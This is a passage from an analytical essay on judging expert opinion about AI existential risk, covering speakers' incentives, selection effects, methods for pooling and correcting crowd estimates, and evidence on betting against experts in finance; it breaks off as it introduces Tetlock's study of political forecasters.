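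Altman's reaction to the break-in is closer to a statement against interest. Axios describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said after the break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Still, his company had just caused an embarrassing incident, and promising caution was an obvious way to calm its critics.

Sacks also has interests at stake, as a venture capitalist and as a member of an administration that has resisted strict regulation. Investors in start-ups tend to lose from rules that favour large companies. When he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", he said roughly what we would expect from him whether or not the fear was justified. Anyone can check his argument about fixed costs against the text of a bill, so that argument doesn't depend on his motives.

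People who want more regulation also make the charge of capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei shouldn't set the pace of AI development even if his concern is genuine, because his company is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both positions are consistent with a high estimate of the risk. Capture is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but it only makes Amodei's warning weaker evidence of danger, by bringing its likelihood ratio closer to 1.

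### What alignment researchers stand to gain

Alignment researchers' salaries, grants and standing depend on other people believing that AI is dangerous, so a listener should be as suspicious of their warnings as of a company's reassurances. Suppose an alignment researcher would call the risk serious 95% of the time if it is and 85% of the time if it isn't. A warning is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't, so it raises a listener's estimate from 20% to 22%. If the same researcher says that the risk is small, that statement is one third as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't, and the estimate falls from 20% to 8%.

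Alignment researchers speak against their own interest when they say something reassuring. Shah and Christiano did so in 2019, when they gave relatively low estimates of AI risk that made the case for their own field less urgent. Researchers also do so when they report that a feared behaviour didn't appear in an experiment, or that a favourite theory has failed. A sceptic looking for good evidence would do better to collect these admissions than to argue with the field's most alarming claims.

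Many alignment researchers now work for AI companies. The signers of the July letter include the heads of alignment teams at Anthropic, Google and Meta. People in such jobs benefit most if the public believes that AI is dangerous but that careful companies can manage the danger. That is close to Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risks very small. Saying that no company should build more powerful systems would hurt their interests more than a general warning would.

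Interest doesn't always predict opinion as neatly as these examples suggest. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.6 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.3). But they were less likely to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.9 compared with 2.3), although they had more to lose from delays. With fewer than twenty people from industry, either difference could be due to chance. The survey shows no sign that working in industry has a large effect on people's answers, so a listener shouldn't assume that everyone paid by an AI company would deny the risk.

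### How many famous voices to expect

Most people hear only the opinions that journalists, campaigners and companies choose to publicise. Because of this selection, a statement can be nearly useless as evidence even if the speaker is well informed and has nothing to gain or lose.

Suppose there are 50 famous AI researchers, each of whom would dismiss the risk 10% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. If you pick one in advance and that person dismisses the risk, the likelihood ratio is one half. Now suppose a journalist who wants a famous sceptic asks them one by one until someone dismisses the risk. If the researchers answer independently, the journalist will succeed 99.5% of the time if the risk is real and more than 99.99% of the time if it isn't, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. A reader who sees only the resulting interview learns that at least one famous researcher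 is unconvinced, which was nearly certain whether or not the risk is real.

Campaigners who publicise warnings use the same filter. In October 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety drew attention to the five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists among the signatories. There are a few hundred living Nobel laureates, so an energetic campaign could very likely find five who were worried about AI, whether or not they were right to be.

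The number of signatures on the July letter needs a similar check. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 1,095 signers among about 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or 4%. In ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If staff at these companies held similar views, about 10,000 of them would be that worried, roughly nine times the number who signed, so the total by itself isn't surprising.

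The seniority of the signers is more surprising. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer. That must be far more than 4% of the people in such posts, and these people know more than most about what is coming. But the organisers probably tried hardest to recruit them, and two of the four work for companies that endorsed the letter.

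One way to avoid the filter is to choose the people before finding out what they think. The three researchers who shared the Turing Award are a convenient group because the judges didn't choose them for their opinions about extinction. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, warn of the danger, and the third dismisses it. If each would warn 60% of the time when the risk is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.67, or 1.5, which raises an estimate from 20% to 27%. That increase is probably too large, because the calculation treats Hinton and Bengio as independent, and they have worked together and influenced each other for decades.

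## Combining estimates from groups that disagree

Someone who gives weight to both communities still has to combine their estimates into one number. Suppose machine learning researchers put the risk at 5% and alignment researchers put it at 25%. These are the medians from ESPAI and the February 2026 summit. The summit question covered every cause, not only AI, so the combined figures below are only illustrations. There are several ways to average the two estimates, but the best combined estimate is sometimes higher or lower than both.

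### Two kinds of average

The simplest method is to average the two probabilities, 5% and 25%, which gives 15%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 19 and 1 to 3 multiply to 1/57, and the square root gives odds of about 1 to 7.55, or a probability of 11.7%.

The methods give very different results when the estimates are orders of magnitude apart. In the table, 0.12% and 20% are the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The last row pairs Yampolskiy's 99% with one in a million, which stands in for LeCun's "effectively zero".

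| Estimates | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 15% | 11.7% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% and 99% | 49.5% | 1.0% |

The average is correct if the listener thinks one group has the right probability but can't tell which. The geometric mean suits a listener who thinks both groups are estimating the same figure and are as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It is also convenient when both groups update on new evidence. Suppose they learn of a result that is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives the same result whether the listener combines the estimates before or after this update, but the average gives 34.6% if the listener combines them first and 31.8% if they combine them afterwards.

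Both methods have weaknesses. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero. The average barely changes whether the sceptics say 0.12% or one in a million, although those are very different beliefs. For estimates of 5% and 25%, the choice of method matters little, and anything from 12% to 15% is a reasonable compromise.

Whether the listener averages groups or people matters more. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents and the summit survey had 59. If everyone had given their own group's median and each person counted equally, the average would be 5.4%, because summit attendees would make up only 2% of the total.

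### How many people a crowd is worth

Counting each person equally makes sense only if their errors are independent. People who took the same courses and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. If any two people's errors have correlation r (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the average of n people is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

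n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation | 10 people are worth | 59 people are worth | 2,778 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 2,778 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between its members is r, a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/r independent people. At a correlation of 0.3, ESPAI's thousands of respondents are worth hardly more than the 59 summit attendees. This is a good reason to combine the estimates of groups instead of individuals.

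The correlation may differ between the two groups. Many people who lead safety organisations learned about the subject from the same few writers, while machine learning researchers work on a wider range of problems. If the correlations were 0.5 and 0.1, the summit attendees would count as two independent people and the ESPAI respondents as ten. Weighting the groups one to five in the geometric mean would give 6.7%. These correlations are hypothetical. Measuring the real ones would require many questions with known answers, and there are none about existential risk.

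### Extremizing

Forecasters sometimes push a combined estimate further from 50%, which is called extremizing. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true. Each estimates 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and estimate 90%. Extremizing corrects for each person having only part of the evidence. If both had seen the same piece, 75% would be correct and extremizing would make the estimate worse.

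Pushing away from 50% works here only because both people started there. The push has to be away from the starting point the forecasters shared. In the earlier weather example, two informative forecasters who say "rain" each arrive at 43%, but the right combined estimate is 69% if they use different evidence. Extremizing their 43% away from 50% by the same amount as before would instead lower it to 36%.

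For AI risk, there is no agreed starting point. Suppose a listener takes the geometric mean of 11.7% and multiplies its distance from the starting point by 1.5, measured on the logarithm of the odds. If the starting point is 50%, the result is 4.6%, lower than either group's estimate. If both groups instead started at 1%, because catastrophes are rare, and raised their estimates after studying AI, the result is 32%. The two communities also share much of their evidence, which weakens the case for this adjustment. A listener who doesn't know what each group started from should not adjust the combined estimate.

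### When the best weight is negative

Imagine two thermometers on a wall that sometimes gets sun. Sunshine makes thermometer A read one degree too high and thermometer B, which is more exposed, two degrees too high. If A reads 21 degrees and B reads 22, the sun must be shining, and the true temperature is 20. The best estimate is lower than both readings because the gap between them shows an error they share. This estimate is twice A's reading minus B's, so B has a weight of −1.

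Thermometer B reads higher on hot days, so someone who had only B would be right to use it. Similarly, an expert group's opinion could be informative on its own, unlike that of an anti-reliable group, and still deserve a negative weight when combined with the opinion of a more accurate group.

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. Suppose both groups are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let *a* and *b* be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of their errors, and r the correlation between those errors. If B has weight w and A has weight 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

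(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)r*ab*.

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (a² − r*ab*) / (a² + b² − 2r*ab*).

The denominator is positive unless the two groups always make the same error, so B's weight is negative when r*ab* is larger than a², meaning that the correlation is greater than the ratio of A's error to B's. If B's errors are twice the size of A's, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. If the groups are equally accurate, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

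For probabilities, the calculation works better in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 12% is about −2 and 5% is about −3. The groups are estimating the probability a perfect reasoner would assign given all the available evidence. Suppose A estimates −2 with a typical error of 1, B estimates −3 with a typical error of 2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.7. Then B's weight is (1 − 1.4)/(1 + 4 − 2.8), or about −0.18, and A's is about 1.18. The combined estimate is about −1.82, or 14%, which is further from B's estimate than A's is.

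The reason is the same as with the thermometers. On these figures, when A's log-odds are too low by 1, B's are too low by 1.4 on average. So when B is below A, both are probably too low.

The same opinion can lower or raise a listener's estimate, depending on whether the listener has already heard a better source. Suppose a listener starts at −1 (27%) and is as uncertain about that figure as about B's. Hearing only B's 5% lowers the estimate to 12%. Hearing only A's 12% lowers it to 14%, but hearing B after A should then raise it to 16%.

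### Why nobody should use such weights for AI risk yet

In the 2022 tournament, giving superforecasters a negative weight could have improved estimates on some questions and worsened them on others. On the four questions about language models and the Mathematical Olympiad, experts underestimated AI progress and superforecasters underestimated it more. Someone who knew this pattern in advance could have done better by starting from the experts' figures and moving further from the superforecasters'. But on the price of clean hydrogen, both groups' forecasts were too low and the experts' were further off, so the negative weight should have gone to the experts. Someone who applied the rule from the AI questions to hydrogen would have moved further from the truth.

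The weights are also very sensitive to the correlation. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Correlation between the groups' errors | B's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12% |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 14% |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 19% |

A measured correlation of 0.7 across ten past questions would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.92. Over that range, B's weight could be anything from 0.17 to −0.65, even if the listener knew the error sizes exactly. The listener would need about 80 questions to have a good chance of showing that the correlation is above 0.5, and those questions would have to resemble existential risk closely enough for the result to carry over.

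In the example, using the best weights reduces the typical error by only 4% compared with using A alone. But if the listener uses a weight of −0.18 and the correlation is really 0.3, the typical error is 13% larger than with A alone. Giving a distrusted group a weight of zero is therefore much safer than giving it a negative one, and increases the error only slightly even when the negative weight is correct.

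The worst problem is that someone has to decide which group is A, and each community has reasons to think the other makes larger errors about AI risk. With the same error sizes and correlation as before, estimates of 5% from machine learning researchers and 25% from alignment researchers combine to 32% if the machine learning researchers are the noisier group, and to 3.6% if the alignment researchers are. The formula would let each side treat the other's disagreement as a reason to move further away. It is sensible to keep both weights between zero and one unless a listener can show from a relevant record which group is noisier.

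### Surprisingly popular answers

When there is no record to calculate weights from, another approach is to also ask people what they think others will say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

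A majority vote gets this wrong, and weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally confident. But those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. The correct answer, "no," gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

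To use the method, a surveyor asks each person for their own answer and for the percentage of people they expect to answer "yes". The surveyor then averages the predictions and picks the answer that more people gave than predicted. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, more people answered "yes" than predicted, so the method gave the majority's answer, which was correct.

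The surprisingly popular method also works on the question of whether Reno is east of Los Angeles, which most people get wrong. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, suppose that 30% of people know that Reno is further west and expect only 15% of others to agree. The other 70% expect 10% of people to say "west". The average prediction for "west" is therefore 11.5%, below the actual 30%, so the method picks "west", and the surveyor can detect the trick question without knowing the answer.

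Prelec and colleagues use a pair of biased coins to explain why this should work in general. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which case is real, so their predictions of the share who say yes fall between 60% and 90%. If the true answer is no, 60% will say yes, which is less than the average prediction, and if it is yes, 90% will, which is more. Either way, more people choose the true answer than the average prediction implied.

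They also show that votes and confidence levels can't be enough on their own to identify the correct answer. They construct two questions on which two thirds of ideal reasoners would say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest would say no with a confidence of 5/6. The responses are identical, but the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. Most surveys on AI risk collect only this kind of information.

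The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The crowd must be very large, people must know how others would answer in each possible case, and one person's evidence must be independent of another's, given the true answer. Real crowds violate all of these assumptions to some extent, but some violations do little harm. For example, if people find the prediction too difficult and just write 50%, the result moves closer to a majority vote.

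### How well the method has done

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no questions, on topics including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions (judged by dermatologists) and modern art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% for general knowledge.

The art prices are the closest analogy to AI risk. Everyone knows that most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so people tend to guess low when shown an unfamiliar one. That is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts the same background knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, while a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work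 expensive from 50% to about 25%. If machine learning researchers all start from the knowledge that technological catastrophes are rare, a vote among them could understate the risk in the same way.

Facts and price tags already exist, but AI risk concerns the future. Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on future events in three preregistered studies. The table shows the share of events that each method predicted correctly. FiveThirtyEight was a website that used statistical models to make forecasts.

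| Events and forecasters | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| American football, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
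| US elections, participants with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly fans recruited online | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown they knew the subject, and worse among football novices and people who called themselves experts. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and FiveThirtyEight's models beat both every time. An earlier study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that the method beat every alternative it was compared with, but Rutchick and colleagues say a majority vote did better in that study too.

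Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, point out that the surprisingly popular method is guaranteed to work only for questions with two possible answers. In an experiment they added later, 199 people estimated the prices of 20 digital artworks. When they divided the prices into high and low, the surprisingly popular answer was right for 10 of the 20, no better than chance. For 16 of the artworks, the actual and predicted averages were too close to tell apart statistically. A method that Chen and colleagues designed for questions with more than two answers got only 12 right on the same test.

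They also warn against using such methods when everyone gets their information from the same few unreliable sources, and give politics as an example. AI risk may be another. The extra question can correct for information that people know they share, such as the fact that expensive art is rare, but not for a mistake that everyone makes without realising. Such a mistake affects both their own answers and their predictions of other people's answers.

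### Estimates instead of votes

AI risk surveys usually ask for a percentage rather than a yes-or-no answer. In 2019, Palley and Soll extended the idea to numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*. They ask each person for their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's, then adjust the crowd's average, which they call pivoting.

Suppose people are estimating the calories in a meal that contains 800. They all know that a typical meal has 400, and each has some private knowledge, which is right on average. If they weight both equally, their estimates average 600. They can't see each other's private knowledge, so their best guess at what it suggests is their own estimate of 600. They therefore expect others to say 500, halfway between 400 and 600. The average answer is 100 higher than people expected, which shows that their private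 knowledge suggests a number above the shared 400.

The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this difference to the average once:

corrected estimate = 2 × average estimate − average guess about others.

In the example, this gives 700, which is better than 600 but still too low. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) recommends adding the difference twice, which gives exactly 800 in this case. The right multiple depends on how many people have private knowledge and how good that knowledge is, which a surveyor rarely knows. Rilling proves that, for a large crowd that fits the model, twice is the largest correction that can never be expected to do worse than the plain average.

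Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments on calorie counts, grocery prices, biased coins, basketball and general knowledge. Both corrections had smaller errors than the plain average in all twelve. The minimal pivot reduced the typical error by less than 1% for one set of basketball games and by as much as 29% for one of the coin experiments. In nine of the experiments, the ideal correction would have been larger than Rilling's.

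These results are more encouraging than those for surprisingly popular voting, but the minimal pivot may help less with AI risk. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, it helped most when the chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%, and most estimates of AI risk are near the bottom of the scale. Pivoting low estimates can even produce a negative probability. If people's estimates averaged 9% and they expected others to average 20%, the minimal pivot would be −2%.

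### Predictions of other people's answers about AI

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) collected the data that surprisingly popular voting on AI risk requires. Their survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, is the one in which most of the computational linguists who answered doubted that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement, and also to predict, in bands of 20 percentage points, how many of their colleagues would agree. But they used the answers to find out where researchers misjudge their own field, not to decide which statements were true.

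Their most surprising result shows why that was wise. They asked whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing, given the computing power and data that could be available this century. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did. The surprisingly popular rule would therefore judge the claim false. Michael and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that public discussion of scaling didn't reflect what most researchers thought. If enthusiasts were simply louder, the gap between 47% and 17% reflects that, and isn't evidence that the 83% knew something others had missed. The progress of large language models since 2022 doesn't suggest that they did.

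People are also poor judges of how well they know their colleagues. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, about 21 percentage points.

The XPT used predictions of other people's forecasts in another way, to reward participants without waiting until 2100 to check their accuracy. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, participants earned more for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that participants who did this well gave lower estimates of AI risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, but the median among the top fifth at predicting others was 0.088%. For AI experts, the figures were 3% and 0.24%.

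The scores are only weak evidence that the best judges are the least worried. The top fifth of the experts was only five people. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect good judgement or only familiarity with their colleagues. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also forecast the near future more accurately, but nobody knows whether this extends to the distant future.

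The forum post *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* asked readers for their own probability of existential catastrophe from AI and for their guess at the average answer from 44 people who worked on long-term AI issues. This is close to the data pivoting requires, but pivoting compares a group's answers with its members' predictions about that same group, and these readers were predicting the answers of a different one.

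### The correction to LEAP's report

Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to mistake for people's own beliefs. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events at the end of 2030, so the 23% was the predicted share of panelists who would choose rapid progress, not the probability that it would happen.

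A panellist who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but expected 23% of the panel to wrongly call it rapid, should have answered 23%. So should a panellist who was certain that progress would be on the border between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid.

Even panellists who understood the question could give the same answer for very different reasons. Suppose one thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 26%. Another gives rapid progress a 10% chance but has less faith in the panel, expecting 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is again 26%, so nobody could tell from the answer which panellist thinks rapid progress more likely. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question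 and given his own probability of rapid progress, so the published average probably mixes expected shares with personal probabilities.

After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a good reason for asking the question as it did, because in 2030 it can count the panel's votes and score the predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. But it should also have asked for each panellist's own probability. Pivoting and surprisingly popular voting both depend on the difference between what people believe and what they expect others to say, which can't be calculated from only one of the two.

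### What a survey would have to ask

A survey that applied these methods to AI risk would need only a few more questions than ESPAI already asks:

1. "What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment by 2100?"
2. "What will be the average of the other respondents' answers to that question?" The survey should say who the other respondents are and that it means the average, not the median.
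3. "Given the evidence available today, is that probability at least 10%?" This turns the estimate into a yes-or-no question. Prelec and colleagues recommend wording of this kind because a crowd can't know more than its evidence shows.
4. "What percentage of the other respondents will answer yes?"
5. "What will be the average answer among alignment researchers?" Alignment researchers would get the same question about machine learning researchers. Pivoting doesn't require this, but it would show whether each group knows what the other believes.
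6. A short quiz on both machine learning and the arguments about AI risk, since the method did worst with people who only claimed to be knowledgeable.
7. Several questions about AI that will have answers within a year, each with its own prediction about other respondents. If pivoting doesn't improve those forecasts, nobody should trust it on extinction.

The organisers could pay people for accurate predictions of the vote as soon as the survey closed, without waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe. They should also guard against manipulation, because a respondent who wanted "yes" to win could predict too few yes votes. Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that makes honest answers the most profitable.

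Nobody can tell which way pivoting would move ESPAI's results without the answers to the second question. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. The minimal pivot would raise that to 12% if they expected their colleagues to average 6%, and lower it to 6% if they expected 12%. Since the field has a reputation for dismissing the risk, many respondents may have expected lower answers than their colleagues gave. But if that reputation comes from a few famous sceptics, an upward correction would reflect the sceptics' fame rather than private evidence of danger, so the survey would need the questions that can be checked within a year.

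## Whether betting against expert opinion has paid

Giving a group's opinion negative weight amounts to betting against the group, and people have tracked the results of such bets for decades, mostly in finance. To be justified, the bet has to do better than both the group and a strategy that ignores the group, and people who recommend contrarian strategies often leave out the second comparison.

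CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research* grades public predictions about the stock market. Of 1,206 predictions by 42 well-known commentators since 2022, 41% had turned out right by late November 2026. If every prediction was simply that prices would rise or fall, someone who always predicted the opposite would have been right 59% of the time. But someone who always predicted a rise would have been right 62% of the time.

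The commentators' 41% score could mean that they were anti-reliable, or only that they predicted falls too often. People with no insight would also score 41% in this market if they predicted a fall seven times out of eight. But if half of the commentators' predictions were for a rise, 41% would be worse than guessing.

### Past losers and past winners

The best-known evidence for betting against the crowd comes from De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* They suspected that investors overreact to dramatic news, so that prices rise too far after good news and fall too far after bad. They tested this using monthly returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1926 to 1982. At the end of every third year from 1932 to 1977, they picked the 35 best and 35 worst performers of the previous three years and followed both groups for the next three.

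On average over the 16 test periods, the past losers beat the market by 19.6% and the past winners trailed it by 5.0%. A gap of 24.6 percentage points would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Investors had to wait for most of it, since the gap was only 5.4 points after the first year. The figures leave out trading costs.

The losers made most of their gains in January. One explanation is that investors sell losing stocks in December to reduce their tax bills, and the prices then recover. But De Bondt and Thaler found that the January gains were still unusually large five years after they picked the stocks, which is hard to explain by one December's selling.

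The pattern held up when others extended the data. Clements, Drew and colleagues (2009) found in *The death of the overreaction anomaly?* that from 1983 to 2003 past losers beat the market by 53.7% over three years, while past winners fell about 4% behind. But the losers tended to be small companies with low prices relative to their accounting value, which usually earn higher returns anyway. After allowing for this, Clements and colleagues found no statistically significant remaining profit. They think contrarian investors were simply being paid for taking risks.

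Chopra, Lakonishok and Ritter (1992), in *Measuring Abnormal Performance*, adjusted for company size and sensitivity to the market, and still found that extreme past losers beat extreme past winners by 5–10% a year. The effect was much stronger among small firms. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) described the interpretation of such results as unsettled, and their own main result points the other way: stocks that had done well over the past three to twelve months tended to keep doing well for up to a year. The crowd's recent favourites were therefore worth buying for a few months but avoiding over a few years, so someone who knew only that "investors overreact" wouldn't know whether to buy them.

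Strategies like these also tend to earn less once people know about them. *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* found that returns on published strategies fell by about half after publication, and by 72% counting only the years after 2005. After trading costs, the fall was 93%. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 such strategies in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading allow the returns to persist elsewhere.

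### What investors say they expect

De Bondt and Thaler inferred investors' opinions from prices, while Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, used six surveys taken between 1963 and 2011. The surveys covered individual investors, finance chiefs at large companies and writers of investment newsletters. Expected returns in all six rose and fell together, and they were high after prices had already risen.

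Greenwood and Shleifer compared these answers with economists' estimates of future returns. One common estimate uses dividends divided by share prices, because returns have tended to be poor after prices were high relative to dividends. If investors thought the way standard economic models assume, the surveys and the estimates would be perfectly correlated. But the correlation with the dividend measure was negative in all six surveys, from −0.19 to −0.57. Another estimate, based on consumption and wealth, had no consistent relationship with the surveys.

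Higher expected returns in the surveys were weakly associated with lower actual returns afterwards. In the Gallup survey of individual investors, each extra percentage point of expected return was followed by about two points less actual return over the next year, but that result could easily be due to chance. Over three years, the difference was about 7.5 points and statistically significant. Only two of the five surveys with enough data gave a significant result over three years. The Gallup data also cover only about fifteen years, or five separate three-year periods, and those years include two major crashes.

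Professionals don't seem to make the same mistake. *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios* (Dahlquist and Ibert) found that large asset managers expect higher returns when shares are cheap, the opposite of what ordinary investors expect. *Institutions' Return Expectations Across Assets and Time* (Dahlquist and Ibert, 2026) found much the same among pension funds, investment consultants and professional forecasters. A saver who wanted to do the opposite of the public could have listened to the professionals instead, without having to judge how far to reverse the public's expectations.

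### Betting against Jim Cramer

Jim Cramer is an American television host who recommends stocks, and people often joke that investors should do the opposite of what he says. In March 2023 Tuttle Capital Management launched two exchange-traded funds based on his recommendations, which anyone could buy and sell like shares. One bought the stocks he recommended, and the other, the Inverse Cramer Tracker, sold them short so that it would gain if they fell.

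By August 2023, the fund that followed Jim Cramer had gained 2.2% according to Fortune (2023), or about 3.7% according to Brewster's *Long Jim Cramer ETF Closes After $1.3M in Inflows* (2023). The fund that bet against him had lost about 4.4%. The first fund closed in September, having attracted only $1.3 million. The second stopped trading on 13 February 2024, having lost 15% since its launch, according to InvestmentNews' *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (2024).

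We can't conclude much about Cramer from either result. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by more than 20% while the inverse fund was open, so a fund that bet against almost any large American stocks would have lost money. Cramer's picks may even have been worse than average, since the fund that followed him returned considerably less than the S&P 500, which gained about 10% between March and August 2023. Less than a year of trading in one rising market is also far too short a test.

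| Bet | Follow the group | Do the opposite | Ignore the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market commentators since 2022, share of predictions right | 41% | 59% | 62% |
| Cramer's stock picks, March to August 2023 | +2.2% | −4.4% | About +10% |
| Past winners and losers, 1933–1980, three-year return relative to the market | −5.0% | +19.6% | 0% |

Reversal beat both alternatives only in the last row, and economists still dispute whether the extra return was a reward for good judgement or for risk.

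### What a price changes

Even a clear profit from betting against investors wouldn't show that the truth tends to be the opposite of what they believe. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if a company's new product succeeds and nothing if it fails. Most new products have a 30% chance of success, but this one has a 70% chance. Analysts estimate 80%, and investors who believe them bid the price up to $80. Anyone who sells at that price makes an average profit of $10. Yet the analysts were right that the product was much more likely to succeed than most, and anyone who reversed their estimate to 20% would be badly wrong.

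Shleifer (2019), in *The Return of Survey Expectations*, describes a study of American stocks from 1981 to 2015. The stocks whose earnings analysts expected to grow fastest returned an average of 3% over the next year, while those with the lowest growth forecasts returned 15%. But the favourites did include many more companies that went on to grow exceptionally fast, and analysts were wrong only in overestimating how many there would be. Their forecasts were informative about companies even though it paid to bet against the stocks they liked best.

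Investors trade at a price that already reflects the crowd's opinion, so they profit only if that opinion is too strong or too weak. A survey of machine learning researchers has no such price. Nobody is selling a claim on catastrophe at the median ESPAI respondent's 5%, and nobody could collect on it after human extinction. If such a bet were possible, an alignment researcher with good reasons for believing 25% should want to take it, but the expected profit would come from those reasons, not from the fact that the other group said 5%.

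Estimates of AI risk have more in common with forecasts of inflation than with forecasts of asset prices. Greenwood and Shleifer point out that surveys are useful for predicting inflation and employment, and that people in the market sometimes forecast these better than sophisticated statistical models do. The same people predict asset prices badly, perhaps because prices already reflect what everyone expects.

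Overreaction could still distort a survey, even though a survey has no market price. If researchers overreact to each new AI system, a listener should discount part of each change in their forecasts. But ESPAI respondents, who brought their forecasts forward after ChatGPT, don't seem to have overreacted. AI has since progressed faster than many of their revised forecasts implied, so discounting the change would have made a listener's own forecasts less accurate.

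### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters, ran the best-known test of expert judgement outside finance. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

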